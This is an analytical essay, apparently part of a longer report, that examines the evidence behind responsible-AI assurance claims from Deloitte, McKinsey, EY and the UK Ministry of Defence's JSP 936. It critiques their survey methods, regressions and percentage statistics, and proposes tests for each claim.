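The experts worked in financial services, at a car company and at a non-profit. The team found them through its own contacts and their referrals. Most thought the framework was comprehensive and easy to learn, but their criticisms are more informative than their praise, because people recruited through acquaintances have some reason to be polite. One expert repeatedly called the framework too high-level, another thought it was less suitable for general-purpose AI, and a third could not imagine any organisation they had worked with submitting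 to outside assurance.

Kim and colleagues call their evidence "exploratory rather than confirmatory". A randomised longitudinal study could show whether the framework makes systems better, but they considered such a study out of scope. It is a separate claim that the grades predict which systems will fail, and that could also be tested but hasn't been.

The claim about prediction would be much easier to test. Assessors could grade 200 systems before launch, seal the grades, and then check whether they predicted which systems their owners withdrew within two years. Even a few dozen grades would show whether the framework puts almost every system in the same category.

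### How much evidence other tools have

Most tools for responsible AI have even less evidence behind them. In *The "Who", "What", and "How" of Responsible AI Governance*, Kuehnert, Kim and colleagues, three of whom also worked on the Carnegie Mellon framework, looked for any sign that the developers of 226 tools had checked whether they were usable or effective. They found it for 82 tools, or 36.3%. (They put the number without evidence at 151, but 226 minus 82 is 144, which matches the 63.7% they report.)

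Even that 36.3% reflects a lenient standard, because the review counted a hypothetical case study, or a test of whether the software ran, as validation. A developer could qualify by describing how an imaginary bank might use a checklist. But the reviewers could count only checks that the developers had mentioned, and a company may have tested a tool without publishing the results.

It is also unclear how reliable the figure is. Two of the reviewers independently labelled a small subset of the tools, then divided up the rest. They report strong agreement on which stage of development a tool addressed (Krippendorff's alpha 0.88) and which role it was for (0.82), but give no agreement score for whether it had been validated, which is the label people quote. "About two-thirds" is probably near the truth, but the decimal is not reliable. The review also left out high-level guidance and purely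 conceptual papers, so it doesn't directly cover broad assurance frameworks. Those are harder to test, so there is little reason to expect them to have better evidence.

Berman and colleagues' smaller review gives more detail on what evaluators did. Nine of its 37 publications described workshops, seven relied on worked examples, and three reported the developers' own experience of using the tool. Only four discussed effectiveness directly, and two of those studied "initial effectiveness", one in a classroom and one in a series of pilot workshops. Berman and colleagues chose the tools for variety, so these counts can't be used to estimate percentages for the whole field.

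Usability studies are worth doing because people can't benefit from a tool they can't operate. But a usable tool may still be ineffective, and ease of use can even make it less effective. Berman and colleagues cite an evaluation noting that automating a tool made its users more efficient but might leave them understanding less, because they explored less. Many of these tools are meant to interrupt developers' habits and make them think about people they would otherwise overlook, so developers may well rate such a tool as inconvenient because it is working.

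The settings are also artificial. Evaluators often gave one person a public dataset, such as the COMPAS data on criminal defendants, and watched them use the tool alone. An engineer who spots an unfair model in such a study only has to report it. At work, the same engineer may have to persuade a manager to delay a launch, and even a tool that detects unfairness well can fail at that point.

### Whether prediction is too much to ask

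Developers of these tools can fairly object that they have small budgets and that a long trial would be out of date before it finished. Berman and colleagues, who have built such tools, warn that a narrow focus on evaluation could suppress innovation. They also note that experimenters usually assume the thing they are testing stays the same, whereas developers keep updating both the tools and the AI systems. For goals such as fairness, people may not agree on what outcome to measure.

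EPSS suggests that constant change need not prevent testing. FIRST has replaced the model more than once and recalculates the scores every day, but researchers can still test it because each score has a date and a deadline. Jacobs and colleagues showed that the third version was better than the second, scoring 0.779 against 0.429 on a measure that combines efficiency and coverage across all cut-offs. Researchers could test an assurance framework the same way if its publisher numbered the versions and assessors dated their ratings.

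The lack of an agreed outcome is a harder problem, but it affects only some claims. People disagree about what makes a hiring system fair, but much less about whether its owner withdrew it within a year or a court ruled against it. A publisher could start by predicting events like those.

A new framework also doesn't need strong evidence if its publisher makes only modest claims. For example, *Toward AI epidemiology* proposes having a language model score the advice that AI systems give to professionals such as doctors and lenders. Its author expects advice that follows policy and evidence to lead to better outcomes, but explains when this could fail, for instance when a policy is out of date. The paper presents the link to outcomes as a hypothesis for a later stage of research and specifies the statistical tests in advance. So far it reports only that the scoring model gave the same scores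 when run twice on a published set of conversations, and it doesn't claim that this shows the scores predict harm.

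## Consultancy frameworks: Deloitte, McKinsey and EY

Deloitte, McKinsey and EY all publish survey-based figures on how much people trust a company or how well it governs its AI. For TrustID, Deloitte asks customers or workers what they think of a brand, an employer or an AI tool. McKinsey's AI Trust Maturity Model turns managers' answers about their organisation's practices into a maturity score, a rating on ordered levels. For its Responsible AI Pulse, EY asks executives which safeguards their company has and what AI has done for the business. All three firms sell advice on improving what they measure, which is a good reason to check the figures, though it doesn't make them wrong.

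### How TrustID works

Deloitte's TrustID divides trust into four factors: humanity, transparency, capability and reliability. In its public questionnaire, the *HX TrustID Customer Survey* (2022), customers rate one statement for each factor on a seven-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". The humanity statement, for example, is that the brand "demonstrates empathy and kindness towards me, and treats everyone fairly".

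A factor's score is the percentage of people who agree or strongly agree minus the percentage who disagree or strongly disagree, so it ranges from −100 to +100. In Deloitte's worked example, 46% of customers agree with the humanity statement and 11% disagree, for a score of 35. The other factors score 41, 50 and 44, and the brand's overall score is the average of all four, 43.

Unlike most frameworks, this procedure can be copied by anyone, but it discards some information. "Somewhat agree" counts as neutral, so a brand scores 0 if every customer answers "somewhat agree", and also if half its customers love it and the other half detest it.

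No assessors are involved, so the third step of the procedure is instead to ask whether a different sample of people would produce the same score. It seems they would. Deloitte's *Workforce Trust with AI*, a set of survey results from November 2025, includes monthly scores for workers' trust in their employers. Between 5,200 and 6,300 people answered each month from February to October, and the score stayed between 45 and 48.

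### A regression fit of 96%

The evidence that these four factors make up trust comes from a 2020 survey. Deloitte's *A new measure of trust for consumer industries* reports that the firm surveyed 3,000 customers and 4,500 employees of shops, travel companies and similar businesses. They rated a company on each factor, and Deloitte ran a regression to estimate how much each rating contributed to "an overall sentiment of trust". A regression finds the weighted sum of some answers that comes closest to another answer. R², the usual measure of fit, is the share of the variation in that other answer that the sum reproduces. A footnote gives R² as 96% for customers and 92% for employees.

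Those figures are extraordinarily high for research on attitudes, but the ratings of the factors and of trust came from the same people in the same survey. A guest who enjoyed a hotel will probably give it high marks for kindness, honesty, competence and trust. So will someone who clicks down the right-hand column to finish quickly. Psychologists call this common-method bias, and it raises R² even if the factors have little to do with why people trust a company.

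For *A Matter of Trust*, Dwyer and Page (2023) asked 354 Americans to rate Amazon, Disney and Walmart on an academic scale that divides trustworthiness into ability, benevolence and integrity. The ratings explained 61% of the variation in people's willingness to recommend the companies and 63% of the variation in how much they criticised them to others. They explained only 7.5% of the variation in past purchases, even though the same people reported those purchases in the same survey. The choice of companies may explain part of this contrast, since many Americans shop at Walmart because it is nearby. Still, a high R² between two attitudes is weak evidence about what people buy.

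Deloitte also asked each customer to name a brand they trust and then asked about that brand. This left out answers that could have refuted the theory, such as those of a traveller who finds an airline capable, reliable, open and kind but doesn't trust it.

Whether this choice of brands also inflated the 96% depends on how Deloitte calculated it. Ordinarily, R² compares a formula's errors with the errors from guessing the average every time:

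R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared distances from the average)

If everybody trusts the brand they are rating, the answers hardly vary, which by itself tends to lower this R². But an analyst can run the regression without a constant, which forces the line through zero. Software then usually calculates R² using the answers' distances from zero instead of from their average, which can make it much higher. In an example from UCLA's *Why are R2 and F so large for models without a constant?*, R² is 0.35 with a constant and 0.97 without one, on the same data.

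Asking about trusted brands makes this effect stronger. Suppose customers' overall trust averages 6 on a seven-point scale, with a standard deviation of 1. A formula that ignored all four factors and predicted 6 for everyone would have an ordinary R² of zero, but its R² would be 1 − 1/(6² + 1²), or 97%, if variation were measured from zero rather than from the mean.

Deloitte doesn't say whether its regression had a constant, but the better fit for customers than for employees suggests it may not have. Employees had to rate their current or latest employer whether they trusted it or not, so the customers' answers covered a narrower range, which should have lowered their figure if it was an ordinary R². However, the fit may also have been better for customers because they know a brand less well than an employer and so give more uniform answers.

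By November 2022, the share of variation had fallen from 96% to 79%. Reichheld and Dunlop, who lead the TrustID work at Deloitte, report the 79% in *Trust delivers results. Being vulnerable helps* and describe it as "nearly all". By then they had surveyed about 200,000 people on nearly 500 brands. They had also changed the questions. In 2020, capability meant that a brand "possesses the means to meet my expectations", whereas the 2022 questionnaire asks whether it creates quality products, services or experiences. The 96% therefore isn't evidence about the questions that companies now use.

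For comparison, the New Zealand Public Service Commission's *Appendix* gives full regression results for a similar set of questions about public services. Age, income and other personal details explained 2.7% of the variation in people's trust, and adding their average answer to the questions raised this to 42%. These answers also came from a single survey, so 42% is probably too high.

### Whether the four factors are separate

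A company that scores badly on transparency might pay Deloitte to help it become more transparent, so it matters whether people judge transparency separately from everything else. The New Zealand Public Service Commission found that answers to its questions formed a single factor. Cronbach's alpha, which measures how closely the answers to a set of questions move together, was 0.95 out of 1. People seem to have based all their answers on one general impression of public services instead of judging transparency separately.

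When ratings move together like this, a regression can't reliably show which one matters. In Dwyer and Page's data, ratings of benevolence and integrity had a correlation of 0.89. People who thought a company was benevolent criticised it much less (a correlation of −0.66). Yet once the regression held ability and integrity constant, benevolence appeared to make people criticise the company slightly more, which hardly anyone believes. That estimate depended on the few people who rated a company high on one quality and low on another, and they may be unusual.

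Deloitte makes similar claims. For example, it says that customers who rate a brand highly for humanity are 1.6 times more likely to buy it over competitors if the other three factors stay constant. To judge this, a reader would need the correlations between the factors and a margin of error for the 1.6, but the study gives neither.

Deloitte's accounts of transparency show how unstable such rankings can be. In 2020, Deloitte reported that customers and employees called transparency the least important factor, but that it was an important driver of most of the customer behaviours tested. In a later article, Reichheld and Dunlop also described a gap between what people said and what they did, but nearly in reverse: in the first round of research, consumers said that humanity and transparency mattered more, but their behaviour showed that both were "overstated" compared with capability and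 reliability.

### From trust to behaviour and share prices

Deloitte's data on behaviour for TrustID are self-reported, although it presents TrustID as an advance on measures that "focus on what people say, not their behavior". Participants answered "yes", "no" or "unsure" when asked about each behaviour, and Deloitte compared people who rated their brand high with people who rated it low. It didn't check the answers against receipts or personnel records.

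At least one of the results is also wrong on Deloitte's own figures. The study states that employees with high trust in their employer are "about half as likely" as others to look for a new job. But according to an endnote, 26.3% of these employees "never" look for outside work, compared with 13.5% of the rest. Trusting employees are therefore about twice as likely never to look, but only about 15% less likely to look at all (73.7% compared with 86.5%). Reichheld and Dunlop later made the stronger claim that workers who trust their employer are "50% less likely to leave", though they may have had other data for it.

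Other figures changed meaning as Deloitte repeated them. Reichheld and Dunlop write in one article that 88% of customers who trust a brand will buy again, and in another that customers who highly trust a brand are "88% more likely" to do so. Deloitte Digital uses the second version to advertise TrustID. Both can be true only if about 47% of the other customers buy again, since 88 is 88% more than 47. The 2020 finding that employees who see humanity in their employer are 2.6 times more likely to feel motivated seems to have become the claim that trusting workers are "260% more motivated". That would turn a figure about how many employees feel motivated into one about how motivated they are.

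The boldest claims are financial. Reichheld and Dunlop write that raising a company's TrustID score by one point, say from 40 to 41, increases its expected shareholder return by 4%, or by 22% in financial services. They also say that companies with high scores outperform their peers "by up to four times" in total market value. As with Gartner's "up to" forecasts, no shortfall could contradict this claim. The one-point claim could be tested. Deloitte built a financial model with more than 300 features per company, but the published descriptions don't explain how it works or how well it predicted returns outside the data used to build it.

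A company would also struggle to tell whether its humanity score had risen by one point. If 400 customers answered as in Deloitte's worked example, the score's margin of error would be 1.96 × √((0.46 + 0.11 − 0.35²)/400), or nearly seven points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a one-point rise, the company would need two surveys of about 70,000 customers each.

Even if trust and share prices are strongly linked, success might lead to trust, since a company that is doing well can afford better products and friendlier staff. A third factor might also cause both. Reichheld and Dunlop offer the example of Domino's, which began to broadcast customers' complaints about its pizza in 2009. Shares worth $100 that December were worth over $4,400 by September 2022. But Domino's also changed the crust, sauce and cheese, so the example can't separate the effect of candour from the effect of better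 pizza.

### TrustID for AI tools

In the AI version of Deloitte's TrustID, workers answer questions about the tools their employer provides. It measures trust and can't establish whether the tools are trustworthy, though its wording makes the two easy to confuse. The capability statement in Deloitte's November 2025 results is that the tools "produce accurate, unbiased materials / outputs aligned with its stated purpose". A worker who uses a CV-screening program may have some idea of its accuracy, but can't tell whether it treats women worse without comparing thousands of decisions.

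Survey designers call such a statement double-barrelled, because it covers two or more things but allows only one answer. A worker who finds a tool accurate but biased has no clear answer to choose. If the score falls, managers can't tell whether workers have noticed errors or bias. The transparency statement is worse, because it covers whether the tools are explainable and whether they use plain language to share key information, their purpose, their use of data and their usage policies.

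Deloitte's humanity factor for brands covered kindness and fairness. In the AI version, workers say whether the tools "directly support my specific needs" and enhance their performance, which is close to what Deloitte called capability in 2020. The change is reasonable, since few people would want a chatbot scored on kindness, but the label is now misleading, and the 2020 study isn't evidence for the construct validity of the new questions.

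Trust was lowest among people who work in risk, with a score of 3, and highest among general managers, with 38. Only 56 people in risk answered, so the margin of error on their score is roughly 20 points, and the gap is weak evidence that they know something the managers don't.

### Percentage changes in a score that can be negative

Deloitte reports that workers' trust in agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out tasks by themselves, fell by 61% between May and July 2025. The score went from 18 to 7. Deloitte's *Workforce Trust with AI* (2025), in the earlier edition covering those three months, also splits the fall by type of worker:

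| Workers | Score in May | Score in July | Change in points | Change as Deloitte reports it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 18 | 7 | −11 | −61% |
| Corporate | 26 | 15 | −11 | −44% |
| Frontline | 14 | 2 | −12 | −89% |

Corporate and frontline workers changed their minds by almost the same amount, yet the frontline figure is twice as large because frontline workers started closer to zero. (The percentages don't quite match the scores because Deloitte calculated them before rounding.)

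A percentage change makes sense only when zero means that there is none of something, as with money or weight. Zero on TrustID means that as many people agree as disagree. It works like zero on the Celsius scale, where a fall from 2° to 1° doesn't halve the heat. If Deloitte added 100 to every score, making the scale 0 to 200, the same answers would turn a fall from 18 to 7 into one from 118 to 107, or 9%. Percentages stop making sense altogether once scores go negative. Workers who used only AI tools that their employer hadn't approved scored −2 on one factor, about 15 points below the average. Deloitte gives that gap as −116%, but nobody can lose more than 100% of their trust.

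Sampling error alone probably doesn't explain the fall. More than 2,300 people answered in each of the two months, so sampling error on the difference is at most about 5.5 points, half the size of the drop. An 11-point fall would result if five or six workers in every hundred switched from agreeing to disagreeing. That is a notable change in two months, but People Managing People's *Trust Crisis* uses the words "collapsed by 89%", which suggest a much more dramatic one. The article also applies the frontline figure to workers in general.

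Some figures in Deloitte's November results are hard to reconcile. Deloitte reports surveying about 37,000 workers, but the monthly counts for August to October add up to 17,829, of whom 12,176 answered the questions about generative AI. According to a headline, trust in generative AI fell 35% "since May 2025". The chart below it shows 22 in May and 16 in October, a fall of 27% by Deloitte's method, and a note on the same page gives February as the starting point for the 35%. Trust had also begun to recover, from 12 in September to 16 in October.

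### Whether trust increases the use of AI

Under the heading "Trust fuels AI adoption", Deloitte reports that workers with high trust in their employer's generative AI are 3.3 times more likely to use it every day, and save 2.3 times as many hours a week. Trust may well encourage people to use a tool, but their experience of using it also affects how much they trust it. People who use a tool every day find out what it is good at, and people who find it useless stop using it and say that they don't trust it. The humanity statement also makes the link partly circular, because workers who save hours with a tool will agree that it enhances their performance.

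Seniority may also explain some of the link between AI use and trust. Senior leaders scored 29 and junior staff 6. Leaders may use AI more because more of their work is writing and summarising, and may trust it more because they chose it. Seniority would then be a confounder, a third factor that affects both use and trust and makes them look connected.

The training comparison has the same problem. In the May to July edition, Deloitte found a score of 35 among workers with hands-on AI training and 14 among those without it, and called this "144% higher trust". If employers mostly train office staff, who already trust AI more, some of the 21-point gap existed before the training.

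### McKinsey's maturity score

McKinsey's *Insights on responsible AI from the Global AI Trust Maturity Survey* introduced the AI Trust Maturity Model and reported answers from more than 750 leaders in 38 countries. The model scored organisations from 0 to 4 on strategy, risk management, data and technology, and operating model, which were divided into 21 narrower topics. The average score was 2.0. A year later, McKinsey's *State of AI trust in 2026* reported an average of 2.3 from about 500 organisations.

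Some of what the model covers is easy to check. An assessor could ask to see the defined risk indicators, data quality guidelines and incident response plans that McKinsey mentions. The levels are vaguer. In the law firm Burges Salmon's summary, level 3 means that "all necessary practices are in place", and level 4 means that comprehensive and proactive practices are fully operational. Two assessors who agree on what practices a company has could still disagree on which ones are necessary.

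However, McKinsey based each company's score on answers from people inside the company, and no assessors visited. McKinsey could check the reliability of the scores by questioning the head of data and the head of risk at the same company separately and comparing their answers, but it reports no such comparison.

The rise from 2.0 to 2.3 may reflect real progress, but the two surveys differ in several ways. The 2026 model adds a fifth dimension, for the governance of agentic AI, and replaces "operating model" with "governance". The new dimension probably lowered the average, because it was among the three on which only about 30% of organisations reached level 3. If all five dimensions count equally and organisations averaged 2.0 on the new one, they averaged nearly 2.4 on the other four, and the rise on comparable questions would be larger than the overall 0.3.

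Differences in who answered could instead have raised the second survey's score. The first survey drew on leaders in law, engineering, finance and other fields, while everyone in the second had responsibility for, or expertise in, AI governance, risk or investment. People who run a programme may rate it more generously than their colleagues do, or may know about more of its parts. Indian organisations averaged 2.5 in the first survey, so a larger share of them in the second would also raise the average, even if no company had changed.

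### Circular scoring

McKinsey reports that organisations giving someone clear ownership of responsible AI scored 2.6 on average, while those without a clearly accountable function scored 1.8. It takes this as "reinforcing the importance of explicit ownership". But the finding is partly circular, because the score includes governance, and having somebody in charge is a large part of governance.

If the five dimensions count equally, raising one of them by a full level lifts the average by 0.2. Suppose that naming an owner raises both governance and agentic AI governance by one level, because the questions cover ownership. That would account for 0.4, or half of the gap, before the owner has done any work. The owner's work may explain the other half, or organisations that can afford an AI governance office may also be able to afford everything else on the list. The 2.6 also comes from the best-scoring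 arrangements, such as AI-specific governance roles and internal audit and ethics teams, which small companies seldom have.

McKinsey chose its words with some care, but readers don't always repeat them accurately. A consultant's blog post, State of AI's *AI Governance Has a Maturity Problem*, concludes that "a named owner is worth 0.8 maturity points" and that a company can decide to name one in a single meeting. The post notes that McKinsey's finding about investment is only a correlation, but the same caution applies to the finding about ownership.

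### How company size can create a link

McKinsey found that organisations spending at least $25 million on responsible AI were "far more likely" to report substantial benefits from AI, including an effect of more than 5% on earnings before interest and tax. It concludes that such spending is "not a tax on innovation but a key enabler of sustained value creation".

Only a large company can spend $25 million on this, and large companies have other advantages, including more data, more engineers and more processes worth automating. Invented figures for 500 companies show what size alone could do. In this example, 30% of large companies and 10% of smaller ones earn the extra 5%, whatever they spend on responsible AI:

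| | Spend $25 million or more | Spend less |
|---|---|---|
| Large companies | 18 of 60 earn it (30%) | 12 of 40 (30%) |
| Smaller companies | 1 of 10 (10%) | 39 of 390 (10%) |
| All companies | 19 of 70 (27%) | 51 of 430 (12%) |

The spending has no effect, but a survey that reported only the bottom row would show big spenders as more than twice as likely to succeed. McKinsey could rule this out by publishing the comparison separately for companies of similar size. That wouldn't rule out reverse causation, because a company that has already made money from AI has more to spend on governing it, and more AI to govern.

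### Incidents that stayed at 8%

The best evidence for a maturity score would be that organisations with higher scores have fewer incidents. McKinsey asked organisations about incidents, and the share reporting any stayed at roughly 8% while average maturity rose. These figures alone don't show whether maturity makes no difference, whether it held incidents steady while companies used far more AI, or whether better monitoring revealed incidents that companies would once have missed.

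The surveys are also too small to settle the question. Eight per cent of 500 is 40 organisations, and the margin of error on the change between the two years is about three percentage points, so the incident rate could have fallen by more than a third without the surveys detecting it. The incident rate at each maturity level would be more informative, and McKinsey has the survey responses needed to calculate it.

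McKinsey also says that confidence in companies' responses to incidents has declined, citing the almost 60% of organisations with incidents that viewed their response as "satisfactory or negative". That percentage represents about 24 organisations, has a margin of error of 15 points, and includes some organisations that were satisfied with their response.

McKinsey's figures circulate widely. Burges Salmon notes that the rise in maturity scores from 2.0 to 2.3 appears in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field from a Stanford University institute. In the chapter on responsible AI, Stanford HAI warns that the standardised data needed to track progress on fairness, privacy and explainability "does not exist". So nobody can yet check whether higher maturity scores come with improvements in these qualities, which mature organisations are supposed to deliver.

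### EY's link between governance and revenue

EY (2025) surveyed 975 senior executives in 21 countries, all at organisations with annual revenue above $1 billion. It asked which of ten responsible AI measures their company had adopted, from publishing principles to independent audits, and whether AI had improved different aspects of the business. Respondents whose companies monitor AI in real time were "34% more likely" to report better revenue growth and 65% more likely to report better cost savings.

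EY specifies the population, the measures and the outcomes, but its percentages are hard to interpret without the underlying figures. Companies had seven of the ten measures on average, so we might assume that 70% had real-time monitoring. Since 54% of all respondents reported a boost to revenue growth, "34% more likely" would then mean that roughly 58% of companies with monitoring reported one, compared with 44% of those without. If the analysts were comparing odds (the share reporting a gain divided by the share not reporting one), the figures would be about 56% and 49%, and the gap would be half as large. EY could resolve this by publishing how many companies with monitoring did and did not report a gain, and the same two counts for companies without it.

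It is also unclear how many comparisons EY made. It highlights two of the ten measures (real-time monitoring and oversight committees) and three outcomes (revenue growth, cost savings and employee satisfaction). In *How can responsible AI bridge the gap between investment and impact?*, EY says it found the pattern when it "dug deeper into the data". Testing ten measures against three outcomes would take 30 comparisons, and if none of the measures had any effect, one or two would be expected to look statistically significant by chance.

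The $1 billion revenue minimum excludes small firms, but a company with revenue of $1 billion is still very different from one with $100 billion. Industry is also a confounder, as EY's own results show. Among technology, media and telecommunications companies, 74% had an oversight committee, compared with 61% in other industries. These companies can also sell AI products, so they would probably report more revenue from AI even if their committees had no effect. A company whose AI already earns money also has a good reason to start monitoring it in real time.

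EY has one result that company size and reverse causation don't easily explain. Companies that had lost more than $10 million to AI risks had on average 4.5 out of 10 correct controls in place, compared with 6.4 for those that had lost $1 million or less. Larger companies presumably have larger losses and more controls, and companies often add controls after a loss. Both tendencies would produce the opposite pattern. The result may still come partly from asking the same executive about both losses and controls, because one who is gloomy about AI might exaggerate the losses and overlook some controls. Rushing into AI could also have left a company with both large losses and few controls.

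EY's survey gives another reason to doubt what executives report about controls. It asked respondents to match controls to five AI risks, and only 12% got all of them right. Chief risk officers did slightly worse, at 11%. People who can't pick the right control from a list may not report reliably on whether their company has it. The same doubt applies to McKinsey's scores if its respondents are no better informed.

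The surveys' figures for how often AI goes wrong also differ widely. In EY's survey, 99% of organisations had lost money to AI-related risks, whereas about 8% of organisations in McKinsey's reported an incident. EY surveyed only large companies, and its risks include breaches of AI regulations and setbacks to sustainability goals, which few people would call incidents. Anyone claiming that a framework "reduces AI incidents" could therefore choose whichever definition supports the claim.

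### How "more likely" became "more"

EY headlined its global release with the claim that companies advancing responsible AI governance were "linked to better business outcomes". Six days later, it headlined its UK release "Responsible AI governance boosts business performance". In that release, EY (2025) wrote that respondents with an oversight committee "reported 35% more revenue growth", along with a 40% increase in cost savings and a 40% rise in employee satisfaction.

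This turns a likelihood into an amount, as Deloitte seems to have done with motivation. Companies that are 35% more likely to report some improvement may have improved only slightly. "35% more revenue growth" means that a company which would have grown by 4% grew by 5.4%. A chief executive could present that to the board as the return on setting up a committee, but EY's published results don't measure how fast any company's revenue grew.

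The UK sample was also small, with 100 respondents, half of whom reported a gain in revenue growth. If 65 had a committee, "35% more likely" would mean that about 55% of those with a committee and 41% of those without reported a gain, a gap of 14 percentage points. The margin of error on that gap is about 20 points, so the sample is too small to show whether committees are associated with growth in Britain.

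KPMG promotes findings similar to EY's. *KPMG study links trusted AI to stronger performance* (Lagonsin, 2026) covers a survey of more than 1,750 leaders in 20 countries that connects trust and governance with better results from AI. A larger sample reduces sampling error, but not confounding by company size and industry.

### Verdicts

Most of the claims could be tested, and often by the firm that made them:

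| Firm | Claim | Verdict | Evidence, or the test still to be done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | TrustID gives similar scores when repeated | Supported | Nine monthly samples of workers scored their employers between 45 and 48 |
| Deloitte | Four factors account for nearly all differences in trust | Testable but untested | Ask people about randomly assigned brands, and measure overall trust a month after the four factors |
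| Deloitte | Employees who trust their employer are half as likely to look for other jobs | Contradicted | 74% of them look at least sometimes, against 87% of the rest |
| Reichheld and Dunlop | One more point adds 4% to expected shareholder return | Testable but untested | Publish companies' scores, then compare them with returns over the next three years |
| Reichheld and Dunlop | Trusted companies outperform peers "by up to four times" | Untestable as written | State an average and a margin of error |
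| Deloitte | Workers' trust in agentic AI fell from May to July 2025 | Supported | An 11-point fall, about twice the largest likely sampling error |
| Deloitte | Trust increases the use of AI tools | Testable but untested | Follow new users from their first day, and see whether early trust predicts logged use among people with the same job and early experience |
| McKinsey | Responsible AI practices improved between the two surveys | Testable but untested | Score the same organisations twice with the same questions |
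| McKinsey | Clear ownership raises maturity | Testable but untested | Follow organisations that appoint an owner, and leave governance out of the score |
| McKinsey | Spending on responsible AI increases the value of AI | Testable but untested | Compare companies of the same size, industry and earlier profits before and after they spend |
| EY | Executives whose companies monitor AI in real time more often report revenue gains | Supported, as a statement about their answers | EY's survey, though without the underlying counts |
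| EY | Governance boosts business performance | Testable but untested | Compare audited accounts before and after companies adopt a measure with those of similar companies that don't |
| EY | UK companies with an oversight committee had 35% more revenue growth | Testable but untested | Look up the companies' revenue |

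## Defence frameworks: the UK's JSP 936 and the US assurance toolkit

Defence ministries can order their staff to follow an assurance framework, but they can also keep the results secret. Britain's main framework is Joint Service Publication (JSP) 936, the Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024). It covers AI in drones, command systems, logistics and personnel software, but not everyday tools such as predictive text. The US defence department offers its project teams a self-assessment called the AI Assurance Toolkit, formerly the Responsible AI Toolkit.

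JSP 936 builds on five ethical principles: human-centricity, responsibility, understanding, bias and harm mitigation, and reliability. It spells them out in just over 200 numbered paragraphs, using "must" for compulsory actions and "should" for good practice.

### The ministry's reasons for its rules

Most of those paragraphs are instructions, so listing the claims, the first step of the procedure, leaves only a few sentences. In one, the Ministry of Defence promises that following its principles "will ultimately result in more robust, reliable, and effective" AI. The claim is untestable as written because it gives no date, measure or comparison, and "ultimately" means that it is always too early to call the promise broken. If the ministry's organisations adopt the directive at different speeds, researchers could test a narrower version by comparing how fault rates change in early and late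 adopters over the same period.

The ministry also accepts that some ideas for AI systems may be impossible to carry out ethically, but it thinks it much more likely that a concept "could ultimately be delivered safely, ethically and ..." if people follow the directive. That condition would let the ministry attribute any failure to a team not following the directive, unless independent assessors record, before each system enters service, whether its team has done so.

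The directive's cover note calls it "the aiming point or ideal end state", because many of the supporting tools were still in development. Teams that can't yet meet a requirement should understand the risk and "plan a route to compliance". This is candid, and sensible in a new field, but it weakens the word "must". A team that doesn't meet a compulsory requirement hasn't necessarily failed if it has a plan, and the directive sets no deadline for compliance. Two years later, an assessor might not be able to tell whether a team without performance targets is breaking the rules or still working towards compliance. Giving every exemption an expiry date would fix this.

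### Three requirements, term by term

The second step is to check that terms have measurements attached. The three requirements below range from vague to fairly precise:

| What teams must do | Measure | Threshold | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor the AI's performance "at an appropriate rate" to check that it stays acceptable | Left to the team | "Acceptable", with no minimum frequency of checks | Not specified |
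| Define performance targets clearly, and demonstrate them with a level of confidence that matches the risk | Left to the team | The team's own target | A demonstration of unspecified size |
| Produce separate data for training, testing and verifying a model | Number of records that the datasets share | Zero, by implication | The datasets |

The monitoring rule is untestable as written because each team decides how often a check is appropriate. For a system that spots vehicles in drone footage, one team may check accuracy every week and another every year. If the second team's system fails in the first snow of winter, the team can say that a yearly check seemed appropriate at the time. *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, warns that a system that tested well can fail six months into operational use. The rule would become testable if each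 team had to record, before deployment, how often it would check the system and the detection rate below which it would stop using it.

The rule on performance targets comes much closer to this, because the team must write down a target that test results could contradict. But the directive says only that requirements "should" include "meaningful measures of acceptable performance" and explain how the team will demonstrate them, so the team is advised, but not required, to say how it will measure the target. The rule also doesn't require the team to set the target before seeing the results. Changing one "should" to "must" and adding "before testing begins" would fix most of this without imposing a particular number.

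The directive also suggests that when AI replaces people or older software, the new risk should be no greater than the old. One of the ministry's examples is planning routes for vehicles. Suppose that human planners and the AI each planned 200 routes, and that 6 of the planners' routes and 5 of the AI's were unsafe. The margin of error on the difference would be about three percentage points, so the AI's true rate could still be nearly double the planners'. With 300 and 250 unsafe routes out of 10,000 each, the margin would be just under half a point, and the evidence would favour the AI. "No greater risk" is testable if the team decides beforehand how many routes to compare and how large an excess risk the test has to rule out.

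The rule on separate data is the easiest to check. An assessor can search the datasets for shared records, and a single match shows that a team broke the rule. However, a team could follow the rule and still learn little from verification. For example, consecutive video frames are almost identical. If a team uses the odd-numbered frames for training and the even-numbered ones for verification, the datasets share no records, but the model is tested on images almost the same as those it was trained on. To prevent this, the directive recommends that teams collect verification data separately "where possible".

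Buying AI from a supplier makes the search harder. The minister Luke Pollard told Parliament in October 2025 that JSP 936 applies the same standards to systems the ministry acquires externally as to those it develops itself, according to Parallel Parliament's *Defence* (2025). But a team that buys a product built on a commercial language model usually can't search the model's training data. In such cases the directive requires the supplier to develop "compelling arguments" that the third-party software hasn't undermined confidence in the product, and whether they are compelling depends on the reader.

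The directive is firmer about what happens after a failure. An operational system that behaves outside acceptable bounds "must be taken out of use until reviewed at the appropriate level". A failed test therefore has a consequence, but only if somebody has set the bounds.

### A risk rating that assumes the safeguards work

The main word in the directive's title is "dependable". The Ministry of Defence defines dependability as how much users can rely on a system to operate safely, securely and correctly in a given context, but declines to provide a scale for measuring it. Instead, the people who own the risk judge whether the evidence is good enough.

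The directive has a five-level scale for ethical risk, from minor to critical. Each use of AI gets a rating that combines the likelihood of harm with its impact, and the rating determines who must approve the project. Minor and moderate risks stay within the organisation concerned, major risks go to a body that oversees the whole of defence, and critical risks go to one of the ministry's most senior officials or, exceptionally, to ministers.

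The line between moderate and major decides whether anyone outside the organisation approves the project, so agreement between assessors matters most there. Suppose that two teams separately rate 50 systems. Both put the same 40 below the line and the same 4 above it. They disagree on the other 6, and each team puts 3 of those above the line. The teams agree on 88% of the systems, but kappa is only 0.50, and they agree on just 4 of the 10 systems that either team would send for outside approval. A project manager in a hurry would have a good reason to pick whichever team rates the system lower. *Laying the Groundwork*, the ministry's report on the directive's first year, includes no trial of this kind.

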